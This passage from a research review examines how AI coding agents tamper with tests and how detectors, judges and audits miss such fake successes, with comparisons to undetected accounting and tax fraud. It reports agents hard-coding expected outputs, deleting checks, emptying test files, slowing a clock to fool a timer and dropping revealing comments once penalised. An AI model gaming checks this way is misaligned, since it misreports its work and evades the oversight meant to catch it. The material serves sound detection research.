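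A high score for a category can also reflect only one method of tampering. The same four models were right at least 98% of the time on "reward tampering", but every example in that category came from Countdown-Code, where the agent had removed a check from the test file. They were right only 54% to 72% of the time on interference with the agent's surroundings, such as changing a time limit, though there were at most 43 examples of this.

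### Leaving out a dataset

Quan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacking. They trained it on five datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until they had left out each dataset once.

| Dataset left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | 88.5% | 89.3% |
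| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | 93.0% | 82.7% |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | 76.7% | 63.1% |

AUROC rose on five of the six datasets, and the average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The paper does not establish why AUROC fell on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. One possible reason is that it was the largest dataset, so leaving it out gave the model the fewest training examples.

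After training, the detector ranked transcripts from the Matonski prompts slightly better, as measured by AUROC, but its accuracy fell by 10 points because the fixed cut-off of 0.5 no longer suited its scores. A company facing an unfamiliar kind of hacking would have no labels for choosing a better cut-off.

The trained detector was also more confident in some of its mistakes. Its average penalty, calculated the same way as the penalty in a judge's training, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. On TRACE it reached 3.71, the penalty a detector would get if it always assigned the right answer a probability of 2.5%.

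In a follow-up, the researchers again left School of Reward Hacks out of the training data and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before stating a probability. AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.862 to 0.879, but this was a single run and the gain was not statistically significant. The share of answers with a usable probability also rose, from 61% to 68%. Unusable answers received a neutral score, so the model may have become better at finishing its answers rather than at recognising hacks.

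A change of format alone made the detector fail. A model trained on open-ended transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new transcripts from the same datasets, but training lowered its AUROC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. Training on multiple-choice questions had a similar effect on open-ended transcripts. A company that tests a detector on held-back records from its own collection could therefore get an excellent score that is a poor guide to the detector's performance on other records.

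### Leaving out a kind of hacking

Five of these six datasets include answers that game an automatic check, so leaving out one dataset does not necessarily leave out a kind of hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds more clearly in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, to detect the hacks from the reward model's internal calculations. The Hacker also earned reward for avoiding detection by the Auditor.

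They did this for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), padding answers, and code gaming (hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests). The table gives the Auditor's AUROC.

| Auditor trained on | Tested on sycophancy | Tested on padding | Tested on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

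Detectors trained on sycophancy caught padding nearly as well as detectors trained on padding, but neither kind of training helped much with detecting code gaming. Beigi and colleagues conclude that detecting code gaming probably requires training on examples of it.

Hacking spread between these kinds more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. An agent may therefore move from a kind of hacking that the detector was trained on to one that it detects poorly.

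In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment within programming. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, which could edit the tests in some attempts but not in others. They instructed the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts, and a fixed rule labelled the rest as honest.

Their main detector, MultiMax, reads the agent's internal state as the agent writes each token (a word or piece of a word), gives each token a suspicion score and averages the eight highest scores. The researchers retrained it after removing one kind of shortcut from the positive examples. They compared each shortcut only with honest attempts at the same problem.

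| Kind of shortcut | AUROC with all kinds in training | AUROC with this kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests | 0.968 | 0.764 |
| Printing the expected outputs | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Adding special cases for the visible inputs | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The last two results probably overstate how well the detector transfers, because the two shortcuts are very similar. A person who checked a sample of the labels often disagreed with GPT-5.4 about which of the two an attempt contained. Leaving one out of training still leaves many similar examples in. Nothing else in this dataset is as similar to test tampering, so 0.764 is probably the better guide to how the detector would handle something new.

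Transfer also depended on the detector's design. Jiang and colleagues compared MultiMax with a detector that learns how much weight to give each token. They trained both only on attempts with editable tests, where nearly all the shortcuts were test tampering. On new attempts of that type, the token-weighting detector was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.990 against 0.980 for MultiMax. On attempts where the agent could not edit the tests, it scored 0.671 and MultiMax scored 0.959, so a company choosing by performance on known tampering would have picked the detector that transferred worse.

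MultiMax is not always the safer choice. After training the two detectors on both kinds of attempt, the researchers tested them on solutions that a different model had written for another set of problems. MultiMax scored 0.634 and the other detector scored 0.917.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that reward hacking in a coding environment still occurred in most training runs that used a probe trained on data from other settings, while a probe trained on hacks from that environment suppressed it.

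### When the missing kind is labelled honest

In these tests, the detector had no examples of the missing kind of tampering. A company's records are worse, because they contain undetected tampering labeled as honest behavior. HACKTRACE includes an accidental test of this situation.

Jiang and colleagues at first had GPT-5.4 judge only some of the attempts, and their selection rule skipped very short solutions. As a result, attempts in which the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution counted as honest. When the researchers later had GPT-5.4 judge all 4,292 attempts in this group, it classified 95.5% as shortcuts.

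Two detectors trained on the original labels had AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20 for distinguishing these attempts from honest failures, so they usually rated the tampering as less suspicious than the honest failures. Theory predicts this result when the detection rate for a recognisable kind of tampering is zero. MultiMax still scored 0.80, possibly because it uses only the most suspicious tokens, so the lack of a solution could not easily count as evidence of honesty.

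The same rule also skipped failed attempts to print the expected outputs or add special cases. About 3,200 of these attempts were labelled honest in the training data, but MultiMax and the detector with learned weights still ranked such attempts above honest failures about 99% of the time. The training data also contained about 12,000 correctly labelled shortcuts of the same kinds, mostly successful ones, so correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by nearly four to one. Unrecognised tampering may therefore be easy to detect if it closely resembles known tampering.

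An experiment in the same paper tested whether removing wrong labels is enough. The researchers trained two detectors on attempts with editable tests and measured how well they recognised shortcuts, whether or not the shortcuts had worked. One detector used the agent's internal states as it wrote. For the other, the researchers ran the model again on the finished files, asked it whether it had responded truthfully, and used its internal state at the end of a fixed "Yes".

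| Training examples | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 294 shortcuts of any outcome | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 294 successful shortcuts, with failed ones labelled honest | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 294 successful shortcuts, with failed ones removed | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Removing the mislabelled attempts greatly improved the second detector, which supports the earlier advice to leave unverified records out of a detector's training data. But neither detector performed nearly as well as it did with examples of failed shortcuts. Removing wrong labels stops a detector from learning to treat that tampering as honest, but does not teach the detector to recognise it.

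### Why known cases are only indirect evidence

Every positive example in these experiments was a hack that somebody had planted or that a person, a model or a rule had recognised. In four of the six datasets that Quan and colleagues used, researchers had prompted models to hack, and they had also prompted some of the hacks in MALT. The hacks in Countdown-Code were unprompted, but *RH-Detect* counts a transcript as hacking only if a particular check is missing from the test file, so an agent that left the check alone and changed the target number would not count.

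Other collections have the same limit. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the task, had a language model sort the results, and spot-checked them by hand. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues counted a solution as cheating only when a monitor confirmed it, because honest bugs can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. Any cheating the monitor missed would therefore count as an honest bug.

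Agents allowed to cheat may make little effort to hide it. In one part of HACKTRACE, 93% of the cheating solutions contained a comment naming the shortcut. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word patterns to penalise an agent, its remaining shortcuts were largely free of comments, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

Detectors trained on prompted shortcuts can find some unprompted ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 4,000 attempts with instructions that did not permit shortcuts, and their detectors found 70% to 87% of the shortcuts with very few false alarms. But there were only 37 shortcuts to find, and GPT-5.4 had recognised all of them.

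Unrecognised tampering can also make a good detector look bad. In the running example, suppose one detector flags only the 120 crude cases and another flags all 400. If the company checks the flags against its reviewers' notes, it will count 96 of the first detector's 120 flags (80%) as correct, but only 100 of the second detector's 400 (25%). The company would probably prefer the first detector, even though it misses all 280 subtle cases.

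Known cases over-represent the kinds of tampering that people detect most often, and how much this matters depends on why the other cases escaped notice. If nobody checked the records, as with the failed shortcuts in HACKTRACE, a detector may find the tampering easily. If the tampering looks like good work even to a careful reviewer, training on obvious cases helps a detector much less. Testing a detector on a known kind of tampering that was left out of its training cannot represent this second situation well, because somebody was able to recognise that kind.

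### A test closer to the real problem

Researchers could simulate undetected tampering more closely by hiding one kind of tampering from the people or models that label the records. These cases would enter the training data as honest successes, and the researchers would reveal the true labels only for the test. They could train the same detector three times, first with the hidden kind labelled correctly, then with it left out, and then with it labelled honest. The difference between the last two results would measure the harm done by the wrong labels, which ordinary leave-one-out tests cannot show. Training a judge on the same three sets of records would show whether the wrong labels harm it in the same way.

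In an even better experiment, the hidden cases would be the ones reviewers actually missed. Ordinary reviewers could label every record under normal time pressure, and the researchers could train a detector on their verdicts. A second team with full logs and much more time could then look for tampering the reviewers had missed. Those cases would be hidden because they were hard to notice, rather than because a researcher had chosen that category.

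An easier option is to freeze a detector and test it on kinds of hacking that people discover later. Quan and colleagues added *Terminal Wrench* and another collection, CheatBench, after finishing their experiments and have not reported results on either, so their trained detectors could be tested on both. The new collections would first need sorting, since much of the hacking in them may be of familiar kinds. All three designs still depend on someone eventually recognising the hidden cases, because scoring the detector requires correct labels.

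## What audits of AI agents' records show

In the running example, 4.8% of recorded successes are fake. Audits of real agents' records have found rates from about 1% to nearly half. Much of that spread comes from differences in how developers checked the work. In the coding records where auditors separated the causes, weak tests and partial solutions produced more fake successes than tampering did. Judges trained on such records get better at predicting the recorded result, but their developers have mostly tested them on results recorded in the same way.

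### How often agents tamper

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compiled the MALT dataset from 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks. METR staff searched existing records for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", had models sort some records, and reviewed every suspected case by hand. They found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking.

METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not a meaningful base rate, so 103 out of 10,919 does not mean that agents hack about 1% of the time. METR looked hardest where it expected to find something, and it added 1,505 runs in which it had told a model to sabotage tasks, refuse them or misbehave in similar ways. MALT also counts attempts at hacking, whether or not they led to a recorded success. METR did not review 8,229 of the runs it presumed harmless. It expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly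 490, to be wrong, though some of these runs may involve lesser problems such as giving up early.

One model missed even blatant tampering. An agent that had to make a program run faster replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the scoring program would measure almost no elapsed time. The model o4-mini, acting as a monitor, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR's best monitor, however, caught 87% of reward hacks at a false alarm rate of 5%.

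In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents the same 154 hard programming problems, so a contamination rate can be calculated. The agents could read and edit the tests in their working folder. The researchers held back up to 30% of each problem's tests, had model judges read the solutions, and checked whether the agent had changed the test files. A person then reviewed anything that at least one of these methods flagged.

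The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. In the table, a recorded success is a run that passed the tests the agent could see. A "partial method" handles some inputs correctly and guesses the rest, for example by always answering 0 for large numbers.

| Agent | Recorded successes | Hard-coded answers | Partial methods | Honest mistakes | Fake share | Fake share if the held-back tests also had to pass |
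|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 70 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 13% | 5% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 114 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0% |

Outright tampering accounts for at most about 1% of recorded successes, close to the 1.2% of passing traces in Countdown-Code. Partial methods are harder to classify, since an agent might offer one as its best effort. Three of them passed even the held-back tests. All these models date from 2025, and the numbers are small. The numbers are also minimums, because people reviewed only 27 problems and assumed that most unflagged solutions were honest. Gabor and colleagues note that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on more complex tasks.

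Nine other problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On some of them, an agent had almost no other way to pass. Tests that reject good work can therefore cause tampering as well as mislabel honest attempts, and repairing such tests could reduce tampering.

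An edited test file was poor evidence of a fake success. Only Gemini CLI edited or deleted test files. It changed the test program once and deleted it several times, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct in every case. A company that labelled all these runs as failures would have mislabelled real successes.

### Fake successes from weak tests

Most large collections of coding tasks come from public software projects. Each task pairs a description of a bug with the tests the developers wrote when they fixed it. The agent submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and a program then runs tests the agent has never seen. Before accepting a task, the collectors check only that the developers' fix passes and the original code fails.

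Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited one such collection, SWE-Gym, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They took 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on 432 tasks and asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether each was correct. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models rejected it and a short program demonstrated the fault by giving the same result with the original code and the developers' fix but a different result with the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined.

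These fakes were not tampering, since the agent could neither see nor edit the tests. In one example, a patch to a data analysis library passed every test but ignored an option that users can set, an ordinary mistake that no test covered. The rule detects only patches that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. It may also mark correct patches wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches it had marked wrong, one agreed with the rule on 10 and the other on 12. The figure also concerns different patches from one fairly small model, and a stronger agent might make fewer mistakes.

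The opposite error was even more common. The models examined the tests for 2,001 tasks, and 55% of the tasks had a test that would reject some correct fixes. One task asked the agent to add a warning but did not specify the wording, and the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In the original training set, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts had a test that would reject some correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. The running example assumed that no real success is ever labelled a failure, which is clearly untrue of real coding records.

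### Whether cleaner records train better agents

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning on different versions of the tasks, with 512 tasks in each version and three training runs per version. They tested the agents on new tasks from two other collections. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
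| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, leaving out those never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited version left out or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, and it gained 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original. Leaving out the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not help on average. With this training method, the agent learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, so a faulty test does little harm there. Faulty tests did harm on tasks where some attempts passed, because the reward favoured correct fixes that happened to match the test over correct fixes that did not.

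The extra tests, meant to catch wrong patches that passed, made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' finding that accepting wrong answers harms training more than rejecting right ones, but the extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches. The final scores also could not show whether the agent was writing fewer wrong patches, because the scores came from tests that accept some of them.

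Wrong patches made up 29% of a sample of passing patches from the training runs, close to the 26% before training. The agent could not see the tests, so it had no easy way to learn what they didn't check. In Countdown-Code, where the agent could rewrite the test, tampering grew from almost nothing to most of one model's solutions.

This experiment trained agents, and some of the same faults would affect a judge differently. A task that no attempt passes still gives a judge records labelled as failures, and if many of those attempts were correct, the judge learns to reject good work. Leaving out such tasks should therefore help a judge more than it helped the agents.

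### When a judge supplies the recorded result

Many tasks have no tests, so developers ask a model whether the agent succeeded and record its answer. The contamination rate then depends on the model's *precision*, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. A precision of 0.9 means 10% of the recorded successes are false.

The design of a check can greatly affect its accuracy. Researchers labelled 450 runs by hand in which agents used email, calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. When they showed a language model everything the agent had done and the criteria for success, its precision was 0.53, so almost half of the successes it recorded would have been false. They then built a more structured verifier around the same model. It compared each action that changed something on the phone with a list of correct actions that people had written in advance. Ordinary code checked the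 order and timing of the actions and exact details, such as which email the agent had answered. The model only compared free text, such as the content of a message. Precision rose to 0.99, and the share of real successes accepted rose from 83% to 95%.

The second design works only where somebody can list the correct actions beforehand and only one set of actions is acceptable. Training an agent against a verifier can also expose weaknesses that ordinary runs do not. When the same researchers used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which led the verifier to accept messages that contained no answer. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

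### The argument that scale averages the errors out

Developers of judges know that test results are unreliable. For *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected more than 400,000 runs by coding agents and kept about 100,000 to train a judge. They labelled each run using the task's tests and left out tasks that no agent had solved. The judge reads the whole run and the final patch, then answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes". The researchers believe that, with those tasks removed, a large and varied dataset lets the judge learn "a denoised and generalized correctness signal despite noisy supervision".

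Using the judge to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that one agent solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, and the share that a stronger agent solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. The average gap between the judge's scores and the actual pass rates fell from 0.48 with 500 training examples to about 0.07 with 100,000, but its ability to choose the best attempt improved little beyond 25,000 examples.

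None of this tests the claim about errors, because Shum and colleagues also evaluated the judge with test results. A judge that predicted every test result, including the mistaken ones, would have got a perfect score. The tests in SWE-bench Verified are probably better than those in the training data because people had screened them, but some wrong patches still pass them. To show that the judge had learned to judge patches correctly despite errors in its training labels, the researchers would have needed to evaluate it on wrong patches that pass the tests but are labeled as wrong. The 484 such patches that the SWE-Gym audit confirmed could be used for this.

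The argument is partly right in theory. The runs came from about 170 projects, and each project's tests have their own gaps. If a certain kind of mistake passes the tests in some projects and fails in others, the judge's training data includes it with both labels. If the tests miss it 30% of the time, its ideal score is 0.3, which is low enough for the judge to rank it below good work. Adding projects, unlike adding runs from the same project, helps because a labeling error that is consistent within one project becomes closer to random across many.

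Drawing data from many projects does not fix a gap that all the projects share. According to the paper, the labels came from tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. These tests check whether the patch fixed the reported bug, not whether it broke something else. If no other tests were used, a patch that fixed the bug but damaged another feature would have counted as a success in every project, and a larger dataset would only have made the judge more confident in that wrong label. Successful tampering that nobody notices is the same kind of shared gap, so adding projects would not fix it either.

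Two early judges improved results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when they picked the best of several attempts. When the researchers used them to reward an agent, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The judge that caused the collapse was much worse at separating passing runs from failing ones overall. Both had learned from 20,000 runs, but the worse judge's runs included four failures for every success and came from fewer sources. A company that tests a judge only by having it pick the best attempt could miss this weakness.

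### What 78% accuracy means

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a judge that explains its verdict before giving it. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared a run that passed the tests with one that failed on the same task and explained each outcome. The judge learned to imitate about 10,000 of these explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever its verdict matched the test result. The table shows its performance on 43,445 runs from tasks left out of its training.

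| Judge | Accuracy | Passing runs accepted | Failing runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitating explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |
| Always answering "success" | 66% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that accepted every run would have been right 66% of the time, because that share of the runs had passed their tests. The trained judge beat this by 12 points, a smaller gain than its rise from 57%. On one of the three sources of tasks, it was right 62% of the time, less than the 68% it would have scored by accepting every run. Across all three sources, 18% of the runs it accepted had failed their tests.

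These figures measure agreement with the tests. If 26% of the passing runs were wrong, as in the SWE-Gym audit, about 17% of all the labels would be false successes. A judge that matched every label would be right about the code at most 83% of the time. This is only an illustration, since Hu and Chong used different tasks and a stronger agent.

The explanations could worsen the effect of fake successes on the judge. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, was shown which run had passed and had to explain why it succeeded. If that run was a fake success, GPT-5.5 might have argued persuasively that bad work was good, and the judge would have learned to repeat the argument. The researchers plan to examine the quality of the judge's reasoning but have not yet done so.

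### Why honest mistakes may wash out when tampering does not

There is some evidence that a judge can learn more than its labels contain. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that a judge of mathematics solutions, trained only on whether the final answer was right, came close to judging whether the reasoning was sound. Some of its training examples reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so they were false successes, though not the result of tampering.

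The theory of ideal scores may explain why this worked. Faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. If a mistake leads to the right answer 10% of the time by luck, then 90% of the examples with that mistake are labeled failures, and their ideal score is 0.1. Nobody needs to identify the lucky cases, because the failures keep the score low. Sound reasoning nearly always leads to the right answer, so its ideal score is close to 1, and predicting the label becomes almost the same task as judging the reasoning.

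Tampering does not naturally produce these counterexamples. An agent that has found a way to rewrite a test can make it pass almost every time, whether or not the work is good. Failures appear in the records only when the trick goes wrong or a reviewer notices it. Gabor and colleagues saw tricks go wrong when two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions to the fairly tested problems failed the visible tests. Clumsy tampering may therefore partly correct itself, as faulty reasoning does, but an agent that gets better at a trick will leave fewer such failures.

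Tests that reject good work make this worse. In the running example, a judge that could recognise both tampering and good work ranked every real success above every tampered attempt, because real successes always had a success label. If tests reject 10% of correct fixes over details that nobody could have predicted, such as the wording of a warning, the ideal score for a correct fix falls to 0.9. Subtle tampering still scores 0.986, so the judge would rank it above correct work. A company that looked only for fake successes would miss the correct work labelled as failure.

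### Keeping false results out of the records

The simplest protection against tampered tests is to run the tests that decide the outcome where the agent cannot reach them. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) copied each finished piece of work into a fresh environment and ran hidden tests there, so the agent's edits to its own copy of the tests could not change the result. They also listed all 2,442 commands that touched a test file or started a test, and found no reward hacking among them. The list was deliberately broad, but it could not include tricks that never involve a test file.

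Hidden tests work only if agents can't find the tests or the solution elsewhere. A software project's history may contain the developers' later fix, and agents have looked it up. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut off each project's history at the point where the task begins. Even then, hidden tests prevent only tampering, and wrong patches can still pass. In the SWE-Gym audit, where the tests were also hidden, at least a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong.

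A second practice is to take labels from logs instead of the agent's reports. In *ANTE*, the model that produced the training runs also stated before each command what it expected to happen, such as whether a test would pass. A program later read the logged output and replaced 59,212 of the model's statements about test results and 17,407 about whether a command had finished without an error. These numbers show how many labels would have been different if the researchers had used the model's statements. They do not measure dishonesty, because many of the replaced statements may have been wrong predictions or differed only in format.

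A log is only as reliable as the program that wrote to it. In one published run, the agent wrote its own script to reproduce the bug, and the script printed "VERDICT: PASS". A label based on that line records only what the script printed. Ge and colleagues used such labels to train the agent to predict the effect of its commands, but used the hidden tests to decide whether it had completed the task. They also noticed that an agent could force the result "not available" by disguising a test command, so they gave no reward for trusting a prediction of that result.

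Records could also have a third label for results that nobody has established. The SWE-Gym audit left 37.3% of passing patches undetermined. A company could then check such records or leave them out of a judge's training. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, which is cheap enough to repeat for many kinds of coding records.

### What an audit can establish

Even for honest mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide, the contamination rate depends heavily on who is looking. These are the results for the same 1,854 passing patches under four rules:

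| A patch counts as wrong if | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both models reject it and a program demonstrates the fault | 484 | 26% |
| Both models reject it | 656 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 rejects it | 705 | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol rejects it | 1,088 | 59% |

The strictest rule gives the most reliable minimum, although the researchers' own check cast doubt on some of those cases too. The looser rules probably find more real faults and also raise more false alarms. The table gives no maximum, since a fault that neither model detects would not appear in any row.

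The same limit applies when an audit supplies the answers for testing a judge. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 missed no known fakes on the fairly tested problems. But a fake that no method flagged would have counted as honest work, and GPT-5 would have got credit for accepting it.

Auditors can estimate how much they miss by checking a random sample of the records they cleared more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues did this for tests that reject correct fixes. They took 79 tasks that had passed the first inspection and had two models write and run alternative fixes, then debate the results. This longer inspection found a faulty test in two of the 79 tasks, though the models disagreed about one of them. The first inspection had therefore missed little that the longer one could find. A company could estimate missed tampering in the same way, but only for tricks that the second reviewers can recognise.

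## Evidence from accounting fraud, school tests and police records

People tampered with outcome records long before AI agents did. Companies have misstated their accounts, teachers have altered answer sheets, and police officers have falsified crime reports. In each field, the authorities caught only part of the tampering, and analysts fitted models to the records anyway. In a few cases, later events showed how much the original checks had missed.

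### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, and its remaining clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, as did journalists and investors betting on falling share prices. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treated this scrutiny as a *natural experiment*, an outside event that happens to affect one of two similar groups.

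The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to fail, so its clients could not have cheated less in anticipation.

The calculation assumes that both groups had cheated equally often and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct among Andersen's former clients. The normal detection rate is then the share of other companies caught, divided by the share of former clients caught. For corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, these shares were 4.9% and 14.4%, so the detection rate was 34%. The case counts below follow from the paper's totals and ratios.

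| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over fraud | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the regulator | 13 | 46 | 52% |

The researchers' best estimate, which combines the first two types because new auditors were best placed to find them, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing that figure by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing fraud of this kind, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

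The design resembles the earlier comparison between a quick and a thorough review team, but also assumes that the thorough team finds everything. That is doubtful because, by one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to another firm. If the new auditors missed some misconduct, the normal detection rate was below 33%.

The assumption of equal cheating has more support. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of known or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients looked no worse once the researchers adjusted for differences such as size and industry. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

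The fraud cases were allegations that companies settled before a verdict, so no court established intent. The new auditors may also have been nervous and demanded corrections to debatable accounting that an ordinary auditor would have accepted. I think this could have made undetected misconduct look more common than it was, the opposite of the error the researchers emphasise.

### Fraud detectors trained on enforcement cases

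Many fraud detectors learn from the enforcement releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Companies the SEC has acted against are labelled fraudulent and all others honest. But the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every case. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 releases a year, while shareholders brought 220 class actions. If the 52% detection rate for enforcement cases is an upper limit, as Dyck and colleagues argue, at least 48% of this kind of misconduct is labelled honest.

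Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, trained a detector on such labels. It combined many decision trees and used 28 raw figures from company accounts instead of the financial ratios that accountants usually prefer. They originally reported that it achieved an AUROC of 0.725 on data from later years, compared with 0.672 for an established statistical model. AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks companies with enforcement cases above those without.

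If a company's fraud runs from the training years into the test years, the detector may identify the company rather than the signs of fraud. To make the test fairer, Bao and colleagues relabeled the training years of these frauds as honest, deliberately adding wrong labels to the training data.

Stephen Walker argued in *Econ Journal Watch* in 2021 that the published code did not treat all such frauds as the paper described, and that the detector's advantage depended on this discrepancy. Bao and colleagues defended their method and conclusions in the same journal, and published an erratum to the original paper in 2022.

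The dispute concerned known frauds, so settling it would not show how the detector performs on undetected ones. Both the training labels and the test labels came from the SEC, so a detector could improve its score by learning which companies the SEC tends to pursue.

A detector's alarms are hard to interpret, as an older model shows. According to Dyck and colleagues, it identified 71% of the most important accounting violations in data it had not been fitted to, and its users estimated that 18% of companies manipulated their accounts each year. Most of those companies would look like false alarms if checked against enforcement records. Some probably were, but it is impossible to tell how many from those records.

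The Andersen episode could provide a better test. Researchers could train a detector on cases from before the collapse and check whether it ranks the 51 former clients that corrected their accounts above the other 302. Whether a client corrected its accounts would still be an imperfect label, but it would come from much closer scrutiny than usual.

### A tax model that allows for missed fraud

*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that allows for missed fraud. The study covered 550 firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection in 2023. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. The other 513 were labelled zero, which could mean that nobody had inspected the firm or that an inspection had found nothing.

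The model estimates each firm's probability of fraud together with the miss rate, *η*. Like Elkan and Noto's method, it assumes that *η* is the same for every fraudulent firm. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for *η* and updates it using the data. The starting range had a mean of 24% and reflected the tax authority's belief that inspections detect fraud more often than they miss it.

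The labels alone put an upper limit on the miss rate, *η*. Suppose inspectors confirm violations at 80% of the most suspicious-looking firms. The miss rate among fraudulent firms then cannot exceed 20%, because inspectors would otherwise have confirmed fewer violations. If every firm in that group is fraudulent, the miss rate is exactly 20%. If at least 90% are, it lies between 11% and 20%, since inspectors caught at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, of the fraudulent firms. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify from the labels that some firms are almost certainly fraudulent.

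These limits can fail if the miss rate varies. In the running example, they would put the overall miss rate at no more than 20%, when it is really 75%.

Bourazas and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew which firms were fraudulent. Each data set had 400 firms, including 45 frauds, 15 of which were hidden among the firms labeled zero. The table gives the full model's average results over 100 data sets. The last row is the AUROC for ranking hidden frauds above honest firms.

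| | True value | Frauds hidden at random | Less suspicious frauds hidden more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 33% | 19% | 13% |
| Number of hidden frauds | 15 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| AUROC for hidden frauds | – | 0.85 | 0.72 |

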